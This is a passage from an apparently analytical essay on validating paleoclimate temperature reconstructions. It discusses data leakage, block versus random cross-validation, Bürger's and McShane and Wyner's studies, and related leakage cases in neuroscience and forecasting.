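Neither kind of split prevents false skill if the analyst has already used the withheld years to prepare the data. DelSole and Shukla (2009), in *Artificial skill due to predictor screening*, demonstrated this with random numbers. They selected the random series that correlated best with the target over the full record, built regressions from them, and cross-validated the regressions as usual. The regressions appeared to have skill in years not used to fit them. DelSole and Shukla thought the same bias affected published schemes for forecasting Indian monsoon rainfall and the number of Atlantic hurricanes, and that these schemes might look no better than a model without skill after accounting for the screening.

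Screening proxies against the full target record before withholding any years can greatly inflate the validation correlation. Suppose an analyst screens 1,209 white-noise series, as many as in the 2008 proxy collection, against a 149-year target. About 60 of them will pass a 5% correlation test by chance, with an average absolute correlation of 0.19. If the analyst flips the negatively correlated ones and averages all 60, most of the noise cancels and the average has a correlation of about 0.83 with the target. On average, the correlation is about as high in any subset of years, so it doesn't matter whether the analyst later withholds random years or a block. If the screening had used only the calibration years, the expected correlation in the holdout would be zero.

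Real proxies aren't white noise, and some screened proxies surely do respond to temperature.

Other preparation steps matter much less. In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) compared correct and leaky versions of the same analysis on 2,047 classification datasets, scoring them by AUC. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Using the full dataset to standardise the features or perform principal component analysis never raised AUC by more than 0.005 on average.

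Selecting features on the full dataset also had little effect (+0.001) when there were fewer features than observations. In 49 datasets with more than one feature per ten observations, it added 0.018 on average, and up to 0.10 when there were about as many features as observations. The main proxy test had more than nine proxies per calibration year, a much higher ratio than in the datasets where the effect was small.

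Choosing the best of several models by their test scores is another form of leakage, and it is worst in small samples. Roth found that picking the best of ten models raised AUC by 0.126 with 50 observations and by 0.074 with 200. With 100,000 observations the increase was still 0.035, but most of it reflected real differences between models. An analyst who tries many reconstruction methods on the same thermometer record has a sample size much closer to the low end of that range.

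Smoothing causes leakage too. In an 11-year centred moving average, neighbouring values share 10 of their 11 years, which gives them a correlation of 0.91 even if the original series is white noise. The first smoothed value in a holdout block is therefore computed from mostly the same data as the last one in the calibration period. Removing the overlap requires a gap of at least 10 years between the two periods.

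A similar overlap can occur when a neural network takes a window of recent values as its input. Albelali and Ahmed (2025), in *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting*, trained a small network on 1,462 days of temperatures, usually with ten days of input. In the clean version, they split the series before cutting it into windows, while in the leaky version they cut the windows first, so windows near a boundary contained days from both sides.

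With ten folds and forecasts two days ahead, the RMSE was 19% lower with leakage than without (1.68 against 2.09). At three days ahead, it was 20.5% lower. With a single split instead of ten folds, the difference was mostly below 5%.

The full 19% is hard to attribute to leakage. According to the methods section, the folds were consecutive stretches of about 146 days, so only test windows within about a dozen days of a boundary could overlap with training windows. If the network had predicted all of those windows perfectly and the errors were otherwise evenly spread, the RMSE would have fallen by only about 8%. The clean runs at two days ahead also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.47. The leaky ten-fold version predicted two days ahead better than one day ahead (1.68 against 1.86), so something besides leakage probably differed between the experiments.

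### How much random splits inflate scores in ordinary datasets

Roth also compared random five-fold cross-validation with walk-forward evaluation on time-ordered data. In walk-forward evaluation, the model trains on the past and predicts the next stretch. Walk-forward models start with less training data, which would lower their scores regardless of time order. Roth therefore added a control with the same training-set sizes but shuffled rows, and measured the gap between its score and the walk-forward score.

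Across 14 datasets with genuine timestamps, AUC was only 0.023 higher on average with shuffled rows, and the difference was positive in 8 of the 14. Across 92 currency datasets, where the past should help little in predicting the future, the average difference was −0.006.

The gap varies widely between datasets, and its average depends on details of the test. For credit card fraud, the gap was 0.12 in a subsample of 20,000 rows but 0.013 in the full dataset of 284,000. For electricity prices, it was about 0.03. The gap also includes the effect of relationships that change over time, since a shuffled training set contains examples from the future.

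This result is useful evidence that random splits don't always ruin a test. But most of Roth's datasets have far more rows than features, and the average is uncertain because there are only 14 datasets. Random splits should do the most harm when there are few observations, many predictors, and a persistent target, as in a temperature reconstruction. Brain recordings are similar.

### Language models as predictors of brain activity

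Neuroscientists have used language models to predict brain activity in people who are reading or listening. They take the model's internal numbers for a sentence, fit a regression from those numbers to the brain signal, and test it on withheld sentences. In an influential study, Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 models this way. The best was GPT2-XL, which has about 1.5 billion parameters. On one dataset, it accounted for all the variance that could be explained given the noise in the recordings. Some researchers took such results as evidence that the brain, like the model, works by predicting the next word.

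In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the data, focusing on brain scans of people reading short passages. One experiment had nine participants and 96 passages of four sentences. The other had six participants and 72 passages of three or four sentences. Both had one scan per sentence. Earlier studies had split the sentences at random, so the training set usually included other sentences from the same passage as a withheld sentence.

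Feghhi and colleagues built features that contained no information about language. They gave each sentence its own column with a 1 in it, then smoothed the 1 over the neighbouring sentences of the same passage. As a result, sentences from the same passage had similar features, and sentences from different passages had no features in common.

On random splits, these features predicted brain activity better than GPT2-XL in both experiments. They accounted for 81.5% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained in the first experiment and 62.7% in the second. Adding GPT2-XL to them increased the explained variance by 15.3% and 37.7% respectively, relative to the features alone.

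Withholding whole passages more or less reversed the ranking of GPT2-XL's 48 layers. The middle layers scored best with contiguous splits, whereas the early and late layers had scored best with random ones. The correlation between the two sets of layer scores was −0.93 in the first experiment and −0.76 in the second. The random split therefore inflated every score and would also have led an analyst to choose a poor layer.

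Slow drift in the scanner or the brain may not account for everything the proximity features explained. Sentences in a passage share a topic, so the brain could also respond similarly to neighboring sentences. A random split can't separate these two explanations, but withholding whole passages helps. With that stricter split, sentence length, sentence position and fixed word meanings explained most of GPT2-XL's score, and word senses and sentence structure added a little.

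*LITcoder* (2025), which describes a software library for building such models, also found much higher scores with shuffled folds than with contiguous ones. Dropping the samples next to each boundary, the same idea as the gap in h-block cross-validation, lowered the scores further.

### Recognising images from EEG

A dispute over EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp, shows how hard it can be to agree on what a fall in skill means. In 2017, Spampinato and colleagues reported that a neural network could tell from EEG recordings which of 40 kinds of object a person was looking at. Its reported accuracy was 82.9%, compared with 2.5% by chance. Six people had each seen 2,000 images, each for half a second. All 50 images of one kind were shown in one 25-second block, and the test images came from the same blocks as the training images.

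In *The Perils and Pitfalls of Block Design for EEG Classification Experiments* (2021), Li, Johansen and colleagues argued that the network had learned to recognise the block rather than the object. Some of the figures are in an earlier preprint, *Training on the test set?* (2018). With the original data and splits, the released code reached 93.7%. It still reached 92.9% when given just one randomly chosen millisecond of each recording, far too short to follow the brain's response to an image.

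Accuracy fell to roughly chance (about 2–4%) when the network was trained on five people and tested on the sixth. This test removes the shared blocks but also requires the network to work on an unfamiliar brain, so by itself it doesn't show which change caused the fall.

Li and colleagues therefore made new recordings and tested across blocks within the same person. When two runs presented the objects in the same order, accuracy dropped sharply but stayed above chance unless the researchers filtered out slow changes in the signal. When the order differed, accuracy fell to chance even without the filter. It was also at chance in recordings where images of different kinds appeared in random order.

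The most informative experiment used those randomly ordered recordings, with the same arbitrary label for every image in a block, whatever the image showed. One classifier in the preprint got 100% of these labels right without the filter, and the best classifier still got 47.7% right with it.

Palazzo, Spampinato and colleagues (2020), in *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification*, conceded that slow drift had inflated the original result. But a newer network still reached 48.8% accuracy using only fast activity (55–95 cycles per second), and they argued that this filter would have removed any drift. They also tested the networks on EEG from the blank screens between blocks. If the networks were identifying when a signal was recorded, they should have assigned each blank to the block before or after it. They did so 4–9% of the time, where chance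 is 5%.

They blamed the strong drift in the new recordings on sessions of over 23 minutes without breaks, compared with about 4 minutes in the original. They said that people stop paying attention in sessions that long, and only the drift remains. They also objected that Li's team had analysed each person separately, which makes it easier for a network to exploit one person's drift.

The 48.8% is weaker evidence than it seems, because it comes from the original splits, with test and training images from the same blocks. The strength of fast activity can change slowly, so the filter may not remove every clue to the block. In the blank-screen test, a network trained only on responses to images might fail simply because blanks look different. When Palazzo and colleagues tried arbitrary block labels on their own randomly ordered recordings, using Li's filter, their newer network got 15.8% right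 with all participants' data combined, which is much less than Li's team found but still six times chance.

*Still an Ineffective Method With Supertrials/ERPs* (Bharadwaj, Wilbur and Siskind, 2023) answered the point about attention with a randomly ordered dataset 20 times larger than the original. The runs in this dataset were also about 20 minutes long, yet EEGNet, an older network, identified the object 7.0% of the time from single recordings and 17.5% from averages of 20, so the recordings did contain information about the images. The network that had reached 48.8% stayed at chance on both the single recordings and the averages.

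Palazzo, Spampinato and colleagues (2024), in *Rebuttal to "Comments on 'Decoding Brain Representations by Multimodal Learning'"*, called this evaluation ineffective and unfair, and said the claims had no basis in the cognitive neuroscience literature. Even so, the randomly ordered data make it very unlikely that the original accuracy came mainly from recognising objects. They also show that EEG contains a real but much smaller signal, which a test of one network that scored at chance would have missed.

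Climatologists can't rerun the twentieth century in a different order, so withholding a block of years is the best available substitute.

### Correlated series that overlap in time

Training data can leak information about a period even when the target is absent. This has become a problem for time-series foundation models, which learn from large collections of series and then forecast ones they have never seen. Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, traced the data behind 22 such models. Only 6% of the 401 datasets were in no model's training data, so it is hard to find a fair test for all of them.

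Withholding a whole dataset from training isn't enough if the training data include related series that cover the test dates. Meyer and colleagues describe an experiment by Rodrigo and Ortiz, who forecast the number of passengers on the Madrid metro without training on any metro data. When the training data for buses, trains and roads stopped before the test period, the mean absolute error was 439. When those series continued through the test period, the error fell to 248.

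Meyer and colleagues then checked whether the effect persists when related series are only a small part of the training data. They trained a small model on 484 series, including seven stock indices from countries such as Germany, Japan and Brazil, and tested its forecasts of the American S&P 500 during the 2020 pandemic. The seven indices ended in December 2019 in one version of the training data, and ran to December 2020, including the crash, in the other.

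The version whose training data included 2020 did better in eight of ten runs. Its average error up to 1 May was about 190 points, compared with about 217 for the other version. After that date the two errors were almost identical (108.3 and 108.7), which suggests that the extra data hadn't simply made the model better overall. The model might still have learned the general pattern of a crash rather than what happened in those particular weeks. Training a third version on indices from an earlier crash would help distinguish these explanations.

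One proposed rule is that all test data should be later than the latest training data of any model in the comparison. A reconstruction runs backwards in time, so the equivalent is to withhold all thermometer data from before a chosen date, including local records. The proxy values for those years can stay, because the model will also have proxies for the centuries it has to reconstruct.

But some proxies, such as the 71 European series that McShane and Wyner left out, contain thermometer data. A model that uses these proxies to predict withheld years may be using temperatures from those same years, however carefully the analyst chooses the block.

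## Which blocks to hold out and how many independent tests a record allows

An analyst who withholds consecutive years still has to choose which ones. Climatologists usually withheld the first and last 50 years or so of the thermometer record. McShane and Wyner withheld every possible run of 30 years. Forecasters in business and economics mostly use a third design, in which the model always predicts forward from the data used to fit it.

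Holding out a block at the end of the record tests extrapolation, which the reconstruction also requires. An interior block is easier to predict because persistence can fill it from both sides. If the target is an AR(1) series with φ = 0.9, persistence alone explains 14% of the variance in a 30-year end block and 28% in an interior block of the same length. At φ = 0.99 it still explains 74% in an end block, so even an end block is an easy test when the target varies very slowly.

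The choice can decide the winner. At φ = 0.9, proxies that explain 20% of the variance everywhere would lose to persistence in the interior and beat it at the ends. Tingley makes a similar point about length: the longer the gap, the noisier the proxies can be and still beat persistent random series. (In Tingley's own simulation, withholding the end or the interior gave similar results, but that target was almost a straight line.)

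The argument against relying on end blocks is that there are only two, and a reconstruction can score well on their familiar trends by carrying the local level forward. Interior blocks add 118 tests, but these require only interpolation.

### Always predicting in one direction

Rolling-origin evaluation, also called the walk-forward method, makes several extrapolations from one record by moving the forecast date forward step by step, then averages their errors. According to *The cost of ensembling* (2025), most practitioners lengthen the training period at each step, especially when the series is short. The analyst also has to choose the forecast horizon and the step size.

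A single split can give a misleading ranking of models. *Rolling-Origin Validation Reverses Model Rankings in Multi-Step PM10 Forecasting* (2026) tested forecasts of airborne particles up to seven days ahead. On one split, XGBoost, a flexible machine-learning method, beat a simple persistence forecast at every horizon. In a rolling evaluation with monthly steps, a classical seasonal time-series model beat XGBoost at every horizon.

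Such comparisons can mix the effect of the test design with the effect of outdated training data, because the single-split model is fitted only once. In *Quantifying Protocol-Induced Uncertainty in Comparative Predictive-Model Evaluation* (2026), a larger study of the same pollutant, the single split's training data at the median European station ended about 637 days before the test began, while the rolling models had data right up to each forecast.

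Rolling evaluation doesn't make the choice of model reliable. *Series-wise Cross-validation for Global Time Series Forecasting* (2026) compared several validation designs for models trained on many series at once. Time-ordered validation estimated the true error most closely, but no design picked the best of ten models more than 36.4% of the time.

For a temperature reconstruction, the analyst would run the procedure backwards in time, for example by calibrating on 1940–1998 to predict 1910–1939, then on 1910–1998 to predict 1880–1909, and finally on 1880–1998 to predict 1850–1879. Each step extrapolates back in time, as the reconstruction does, and the tests also cover the middle of the record. But the first model has only 59 years of calibration data, and the three tests are not independent because all three models use the 1940–1998 data.

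*Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models* (2026) raises this problem for data from a ship. It cuts the record into three separate pieces, fits on the first 90% of each and tests on the rest. Splitting 149 years of temperatures this way would leave about 45 years for calibration and five for testing in each piece, which is too little for either purpose.

### Bürger's 300 random splits

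To avoid relying on one or two blocks, Bürger split the record at random 300 times. The data were the 22 proxies used for the fifteenth-century part of the 1998 hockey stick and temperatures from 219 grid cells, almost complete for 1854–1980. Each split randomly assigned 64 of these 127 years to calibration and the other 63 to validation.

Bürger ran 36 methods on every split. Each method combined one of three targets (all 219 cells, their leading principal component, or their average) with one of six ways of fitting, and either rescaled the result to match the variance of measured temperature or left it unscaled. The six ways of fitting included ordinary regression, the inverse regression of 1998, ridge regression and RegEM.

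When Bürger calibrated on one half of the record and validated on the other, several methods had an RE near 0.5, similar to the published scores, but every CE was negative. On random splits, RE and CE nearly agreed, and the better methods had median REs of around 0.25. RegEM applied to the leading component and rescaled had the highest median, 0.265. Ordinary regression on the same component had a median of 0.234, and regressing the hemispheric average directly on the 22 proxies gave less than 0.05.

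An RE of 0.5 was therefore an outlier. For most methods, the scores from the best and worst splits differed by more than 0.5. Small changes to a block also affected the scores. Extending the calibration period from 1917–1980 to 1902–1980 raised the score of one version of RegEM from 0.12 to 0.28.

Bürger used the calendar-year predictor to show where the inflation came from. Bürger started with two separate halves of the record and swapped randomly chosen years between calibration and validation, one pair at a time, until the two sets were fully mixed. Averaged over 500 repetitions, RE fell from almost 0.6 to about 0.3, while CE rose from well below zero to nearly the same value. About half of the calendar's apparent skill therefore came from separating the halves, and the rest remained after mixing.

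To compare the proxies with noise, Bürger replaced each one with a random series whose correlations fade very slowly, estimating its persistence from that proxy's record since 1400. Methods that targeted the leading component had median REs of around 0.10 on this noise, and a few runs reached about 0.45. Bürger attributes the 0.10 to the short record, in which persistence carries information from the calibration years into the validation years. The proxies probably benefit in the same way, so Bürger estimates their real skill at about 0.20 for the best methods, but acknowledges that nobody knows how to calculate the correction.

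By Bürger's formula, an RE of 0.20 gives a single-year uncertainty of 0.43 degrees. An RE of 0.5 would have given about 0.34 degrees, so the long-disputed value of RE affects the error bars less than one might expect.

### How significant was the difference?

The proxies did significantly better than the noise with all but two of the 36 methods. Bürger used the Mann-Whitney test, which checks whether scores from one group tend to rank above scores from another. But the test treats the 300 splits as independent, and they all rearrange the same 127 years. With 300 scores in each group, the difference would be significant at the 1% level if proxy scores were better than noise scores in about 56% of all pairings. With 3,000 splits, 52% would be enough, even though the record would be no longer.

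A better test would keep each set of noise series for all 300 splits, average its scores, and count how many sets beat the proxies' average. Bürger drew new noise for every split, so we can't get that count from the published results. For the method closest to the 1998 original, the proxies' median RE was 0.26 and the noise scores were spread widely around roughly 0.20, so noise runs must have beaten the proxies' median fairly often. The study is good evidence that the proxies did better on average, but much weaker evidence that noise would rarely do as well.

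### Objections to the 2006 version

The journal had rejected an earlier version by Bürger and Cubasch in 2006. It published the reviews and replies online, all titled *Interactive comment on "On the verification of climate reconstructions"*. The earlier version included another absurd predictor, the number of grid cells with thermometer data each year, which had an RE of 0.46 and a CE of −0.23.

Anonymous Referee 2 (2006) called the manuscript "deeply flawed" and gave three main reasons:

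- Bürger and Cubasch had altered RegEM. In the referee's view, rescaling its output or giving it a single principal component as the target makes no sense and can only make it worse.
- Other researchers had calibrated on 1856–1926, when there was little trend, and predicted 1927–1971. Their RE for the proxies reaching 1400 was 0.66, compared with 0.46 in the other direction. If a trend in the calibration years inflated RE, it should have been lower.
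- In climate-model simulations with a strong warming trend, RegEM recovered past temperatures well even when the proxies were 94% noise.

The first point looks weaker after the 2007 results, since RegEM scored highest with the two changes that the referee rejected. The second is a good argument that the models did more than extend a trend. They could still have scored well by getting one change in level right, because 1927–1971 was much warmer than the calibration years. A shift of 1.4 standard deviations gives an RE of 0.66 even if CE is zero. The third, like Smerdon's experiment, doesn't show how much signal the real proxies contain.

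The referee also defended a significance test that generates AR(1) series and scores them directly as if they were reconstructions. Bürger pointed out in 2007 that these series never go through a regression, so they can't benefit from a chance match with the calibration years as the proxies can. The test's significance threshold is therefore too low.

Anonymous Referee 3 (2006) found many statistical errors and thought the paper drew broad conclusions from a narrow set of data. The referee considered the assumption most in need of checking to be that temperatures are "missing at random", meaning that whether a temperature is missing doesn't depend on its value. This assumption is false because thermometers were scarcer in the colder early years, which is why the grid-cell predictor works.

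This objection applies to the published version too. A random split makes the withheld years resemble the calibration years, so the assumption holds in the test. In a reconstruction, all the missing years predate the thermometer record, and they may have been colder or warmer than any calibration year. Bürger regards the resemblance as a virtue because it gives a representative estimate for the instrumental period, but it also makes the test easier than the reconstruction.

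Anonymous Referee 1 (2006) thought the main conclusions were valid and useful but found the paper hard to follow. Brovkin (2006), the editor, disregarded Referee 2's tone and irrelevant points, rejected the paper mainly on the advice of the other two referees, and invited a new submission. In their closing reply, Bürger and Cubasch (2006) complained that no reviewer had mentioned their core result, that the trend had roughly doubled the apparent skill, but Referee 2 had devoted a section to disputing it.

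### Why the 2007 and 2011 results differ

Proxies beat persistent noise in Bürger's study, which withheld scattered years, but not in McShane and Wyner's, which withheld blocks. The different splits probably don't explain the different results. Scattered years are the easiest to fill by persistence alone, so a random split should have helped the noise at least as much as the proxies.

The number of predictors seems a more likely explanation. Bürger had 22 series and 64 calibration years, while McShane and Wyner had 1,138 series and 119 years. Persistent noise approximates Kaplan's kriging only when there are many series. With 22 series, the random errors in the similarities between years are about 0.21, roughly seven times as large as with 1,138, so Bürger's noise would have interpolated much less accurately.

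McShane and Wyner's ten-component test fits this explanation. It used only 93 series and held out blocks at the ends of the record, and the proxies did better against persistent noise.

The definition of significance also differs. McShane and Wyner count how often noise does better, so a reconstruction that beats noise in 76% of the runs has a p-value of 0.24. In Bürger's Mann-Whitney test, beating noise in 76% of the pairings would be overwhelmingly significant. Part of the disagreement may therefore come from describing similar evidence in different ways.

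Other differences are harder to judge. Bürger's data end in 1980, before the steepest warming, and most of the 36 methods don't select individual proxies as the Lasso does. Bürger's noise had longer memory than AR(1) noise, which should have made Bürger's noise harder to beat. Nobody seems to have tested these differences one at a time. Running Bürger's 22 proxies on McShane and Wyner's blocks would be a good start.

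### Longer blocks or more of them

Longer blocks leave less for persistence to explain, but fewer of them fit into the record, which weakens a sign test. If proxies and noise were equally good, the proxies would outperform noise in each independent block with probability 1/2, and the chance of doing so in five out of five would be 1/32, or about 0.03. A 149-year record is one year too short for five separate 30-year blocks, and with four blocks the chance of a perfect result rises to 1/16, or about 0.06.

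The table shows the trade-off for other lengths. The last column gives the share of variance that persistence alone explains in an interior block when φ = 0.9.

| Block length | Separate blocks | Wins needed for p below 0.05 | p if the proxies win every block | Persistence's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 14 | 11 | 0.00006 | 61% |
| 15 years | 9 | 8 | 0.002 | 49% |
| 20 years | 7 | 7 | 0.008 | 40% |
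| 30 years | 4 | impossible | 0.06 | 28% |
| 60 years | 2 | impossible | 0.25 | 14% |

McShane and Wyner considered 15-year blocks but worried that nearby temperatures predict the held-out ones too well over such short gaps. They also warned against reading too much into a small dataset whose blocks are not independent. Even blocks that don't overlap aren't fully independent, because temperatures near a shared boundary are correlated and each block helps to train the models that predict the others. The p-values in the table are therefore too low.

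Overlapping blocks don't solve the problem, because all 120 scores come from the same 149 years. Simulating more null series doesn't help either, since it adds no new years of temperature data.

Forecasters can often avoid this limit because they have many series. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) tested forecasting models on 1,000 monthly series, each from up to three starting dates, which gave 2,932 partly overlapping test windows. The study averaged the errors within each series and counted the series, not the windows, as independent units. The same rule gives a sample size of one for a reconstruction of hemispheric temperature, which is a single series.

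McShane and Wyner checked their choice of block in two ways. First, they still withheld 30 years but scored only the middle 20, which reduces the overlap between scores and leaves at least five unscored years between every scored year and the calibration data. At φ = 0.9, this cuts persistence's share from 28% to 14%. Second, they withheld 60 years at a time. Neither check changed their conclusions.

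These checks make it unlikely that noise did better only because of the few years next to each boundary. They are less informative if temperature has a very slow component. At φ = 0.99, persistence would still explain about 87% of the variance in the middle 20 years and 80% in a 60-year block.

### A theorem about the trade-off

Li (2026), in *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation*, proves that no choice of blocks can combine large training sets, tests that cover the whole record, and strict time order. Let α be the smallest training set as a share of the record, and β the share of the record that the tests cover between them. Let Λ be the largest share that any model trains on from after the start of its own test period. Then

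α + β ≤ 1 + Λ.

The proof is by counting. Let T be the length of the record and p the earliest tested year. The tests cover βT years, all at p or later, so at most (1 − β)T years come before p. The model that predicts year p trains on at least αT years. At most (1 − β)T of these are earlier than p, so at least (α + β − 1)T are later.

A reconstruction predicts backward in time, so Λ counts training years from before the test period. McShane and Wyner's blocks cover the whole record (β = 1) with 119 of 149 years in training (α = 0.80), so Λ must be at least 0.80. In the backward rolling design above, α is 59/149 and β is 90/149, which add up to 1, the most that strict order allows. An analyst who requires both strict order and 119 calibration years can test only one 30-year block.

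Li's second result limits the gap between the test and any training data on the wrong side of it. The years in the gap aren't used for training, so it can be at most (1 − α)T long, or 30 years in McShane and Wyner's design. The third result is that, if losses can't exceed M in size, the bias from such data is at most 2M times a coefficient that measures how strongly the series' past and future depend on each other across that gap. This bound doesn't depend on the amount of such data.

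An artificial example shows that false skill can depend on how close the training data are to the test data, even when the amount of later data used for training is the same. Li generated 3,000 random returns and tried to predict the sum of the next 20 from past values, which is impossible. Random and contiguous five-fold cross-validation train on the same amount of later data, but the correlation between prediction and outcome was 0.32 with random folds and 0.004 with contiguous folds.

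The counting results are correct for any data and nearly obvious once stated. They are useful mainly for working out how many years of the record each design uses. The third result is only an upper limit, so it can show that a distance is safe but not that a shorter one is harmful. It is little help for a slowly varying temperature series, in which values 30 years apart can still be strongly correlated.

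The artificial example also suits contiguous folds much better than a temperature record would. Its dependence ends after 20 steps, and each fold is 600 steps long, or 30 times that range. In a temperature record with φ = 0.9, correlation takes about 20 years to fall to 0.12, so a fold 30 times that long would last 600 years.

Li notes that if a series is stationary, training data far from the test block do equally little harm whether they come before or after it. Strict order matters when relationships change over time, because training on both sides of a block exposes the model to the conditions it is supposed to predict. The backward design therefore imitates a reconstruction more closely, while interior blocks are more useful for comparing methods. But the backward design has only three 30-year tests, and even if the proxies did better in all three, a sign test would give a p-value of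 1/8.

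## What success in the instrumental period shows about earlier centuries

A reconstruction can predict withheld thermometer readings better than every benchmark and still be wrong about the year 1200. McShane and Wyner concede that their own tests provide little evidence of how well proxies predict temperatures several centuries back. Climatologists generally accept extrapolating from the instrumental period to earlier centuries, and some have used validation scores to decide what the past climate was like.

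McShane and Wyner recount a dispute over the hockey stick, which disappeared when McIntyre and McKitrick centred the principal components in the standard way. Mann, Bradley and Hughes replied that validation on the first and last 50 years of the thermometer record should determine how many components to keep. This procedure led to four, and the hockey stick returned. Edward Wegman, a statistician who led a review for the US Congress, objected that analysts must choose their method before they look at the data.

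### Twenty-seven models and their histories

To test how far validation can determine a reconstruction's shape, McShane and Wyner fitted 27 models to the 93 proxies that reach back a thousand years. Some regressed hemispheric temperature on one, five, ten or twenty principal components. Others selected individual proxies or components with the Lasso or with stepwise regression, which adds or drops predictors one at a time. Two-stage models first predicted the main patterns in local temperatures from the proxies, then used those patterns to predict the hemispheric average.

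Models with nearly the same errors on the 120 holdout blocks produced very different temperature histories back to the year 1000. Regression on one component gives a hockey stick, with recent temperatures far above anything earlier. Regression on ten gives higher temperatures the further back one goes, so recent warmth looks ordinary. A two-stage model with five components at each stage shows a warm medieval period followed by a Little Ice Age, the cool centuries before industrialisation. In their rejoinder, McShane and Wyner again report similar errors but different histories with the 55 proxies that Schmidt and colleagues preferred, and with 60-year blocks.

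The calibration mean, which predicts the same temperature for every year, also scored about as well as the component regressions. A test that can't distinguish it from those regressions has little chance of identifying the right temperature history.

Cross-validation scores a model only on combinations of proxy values that occurred in the instrumental period. Suppose two proxies, both expressed in degrees, have risen together since 1850, and the difference between them has a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees. The first predicts temperature with an RMSE of 0.30. If the difference is unrelated to the first proxy's errors, the second has an RMSE of √(0.30² + 0.10²), or 0.32. Four 30-year blocks can't establish such a small difference in RMSE. But if the first proxy was half a degree above its average in 1200 and the second was half a degree below, the two reconstructions differ by one degree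 in that year.

Judging by yearly errors can even favour a method that gets slow changes wrong. Suppose temperature has a standard deviation of 0.3 degrees, and a proxy equals temperature plus independent noise with three times the variance of temperature. Three common ways to estimate temperature from the proxy's departures from its mean are to regress temperature on the proxy, to rescale the proxy to match the variance of temperature, and to regress the proxy on temperature and invert the equation.

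| Method | Multiplies the proxy by | Yearly RMSE | Estimate for a century that was 0.6 degrees warmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regress temperature on the proxy | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| Match the variance | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Regress the proxy on temperature and invert | 1 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

All three estimates have a correlation of 0.5 with temperature. The first has the smallest yearly error because it shrinks every departure towards the mean, but this also removes three quarters of the warm century's warmth. In *Assessing the performance of the BARCAST climate field reconstruction technique*, Nilsen, Werner and colleagues (2018) mention this loss of variance as a known effect of noisy predictors in ordinary regression. McShane and Wyner similarly attribute the hockey stick's long flat handle largely to regression.

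McShane and Wyner also expect direct and inverted regressions to give similar predictions. That is reasonable when the proxies predict well, since direct regression keeps 81% of a slow change at a correlation of 0.9. But the predictions aren't similar when proxies are as weak as McShane and Wyner believe these are.

### A thousand years of possible histories

For their own reconstruction, McShane and Wyner chose the ten-component model, which had scored relatively well. They added the two temperature terms because the model's errors persisted from year to year. They fitted the model by Bayesian methods, which produce a range of plausible coefficients instead of a single estimate.

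To generate one history, they draw a set of coefficients from this range and start from the measured temperatures of 1999 and 2000. The model predicts the temperature for 1998, they add a random error, and the result becomes an input for 1997. They repeat this back to 998 to complete the history, then use new draws to generate others. The probability of an event is the share of histories in which it occurs.

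A 95% uncertainty band computed separately for each year will miss the true temperature in about 50 years of every thousand, and it doesn't show how likely it is that at least one of those thousand years was warmer than 1998. McShane and Wyner estimated a 36% probability that 1998 was the warmest year in a thousand, an 80% probability that 1997–2006 was the warmest decade, and a 38% probability that the last 30 years were the warmest 30-year period.

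A single year is less likely to rank as the warmest because it is compared with a thousand others, each with its own random error. If those errors were independent with a standard deviation of 0.2 degrees, the largest would typically be about 0.65 degrees. If they were averaged over separate decades, the largest of the hundred averages would be only about 0.16 degrees. The 30-year figure is probably low because the period includes years well before the warmest decade.

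McShane and Wyner's bands are wide enough to contain all the earlier reconstructions they compared, and to allow for 1200 having been as warm as today. But their central curve closely follows one that Mann and colleagues published in 2008, especially after 1300. The ten-component regression gives nearly the same curve without the two temperature terms. So one of the histories that McShane and Wyner contrast with the hockey stick resembles a reconstruction that climatologists already accepted, and the 27-model comparison can't be dismissed as one between sensible models and absurd ones.

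The model missed the steep rise of the 1990s even though it started from the high temperatures measured just afterwards. This undermines its estimate of zero probability that any earlier rise over 10, 30 or 60 years matched the latest one. McShane and Wyner warn that the model would probably have understated a sharp medieval rise too. They also suspect that even their wide bands are too narrow, because the bands leave out uncertainty about the choice of model and the selection and processing of the data.

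These doubts have little bearing on whether people caused the recent warming. McShane and Wyner say that reconstructions are useful only for detecting warming, and that they are just one source of evidence for it. The main evidence, especially for the human cause, comes from basic science and from climate models tuned to data from the instrumental period.

### How persistence affects a smoothed curve

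Climatologists often smooth a reconstruction to bring out slow changes. How much this reduces the uncertainty depends on how persistent the errors are. If yearly errors have a standard deviation of 0.3 degrees and are independent, the error of a 30-year average is about 0.05 degrees. If the yearly errors follow an AR(1) process with φ = 0.6, it is about 0.11, and with φ = 0.9 it is about 0.20. Treating the errors as independent would give about 0.05 in all three cases.

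The two temperature terms made McShane and Wyner's smoothed band much wider because they carry errors from one year to the next.

*Reconstructing past temperatures from natural proxies and estimated climate forcings* combines 25 proxies into one series and uses years with measured temperatures to compare models whose errors have no memory, AR(1) memory or long memory. A well-calibrated 95% interval should contain the measured temperature in about 95% of years. For land and sea together over 1900–1998, the no-memory model's intervals contained it in 83% of years, compared with 95% for the AR(1) model and 99% for the long-memory model. For land alone, the figures were 85%, 91% and 97%.

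Assuming no memory therefore made the intervals too narrow. But the record was too short to withhold any years, so the intervals were checked against the same years used for calibration, and the results are probably too favorable. The statistical tests also couldn't distinguish short memory from long memory, and the choice between them matters more for averages over longer periods.

Adding greenhouse gases, volcanic eruptions and solar output to the model cut its RMSE from 0.36–0.42 degrees to 0.15–0.17 for land and sea. These variables are known to affect climate, so including them is sensible. However, greenhouse gas levels rose along with temperature through the twentieth century, so much of the improvement could have come without the proxies. A reconstruction built this way also isn't a fair test of climate models that use the same inputs.

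### What could change the link between proxies and temperature

All these methods assume that a given proxy value meant the same temperature in 1200 as in 1950. If it didn't, no validation score from the instrumental period would reveal the problem.

McShane and Wyner consider whether human activity altered the proxies' response in recent decades, which would explain why their model did not reproduce the temperatures of the 1990s. But that explanation would mean that up to half of the thermometer record is unsuitable for calibration, and it would raise the question of whether the response had also changed at other times in the past thousand years. In their rejoinder, they call the assumptions of linearity and stationarity "likely untenable".

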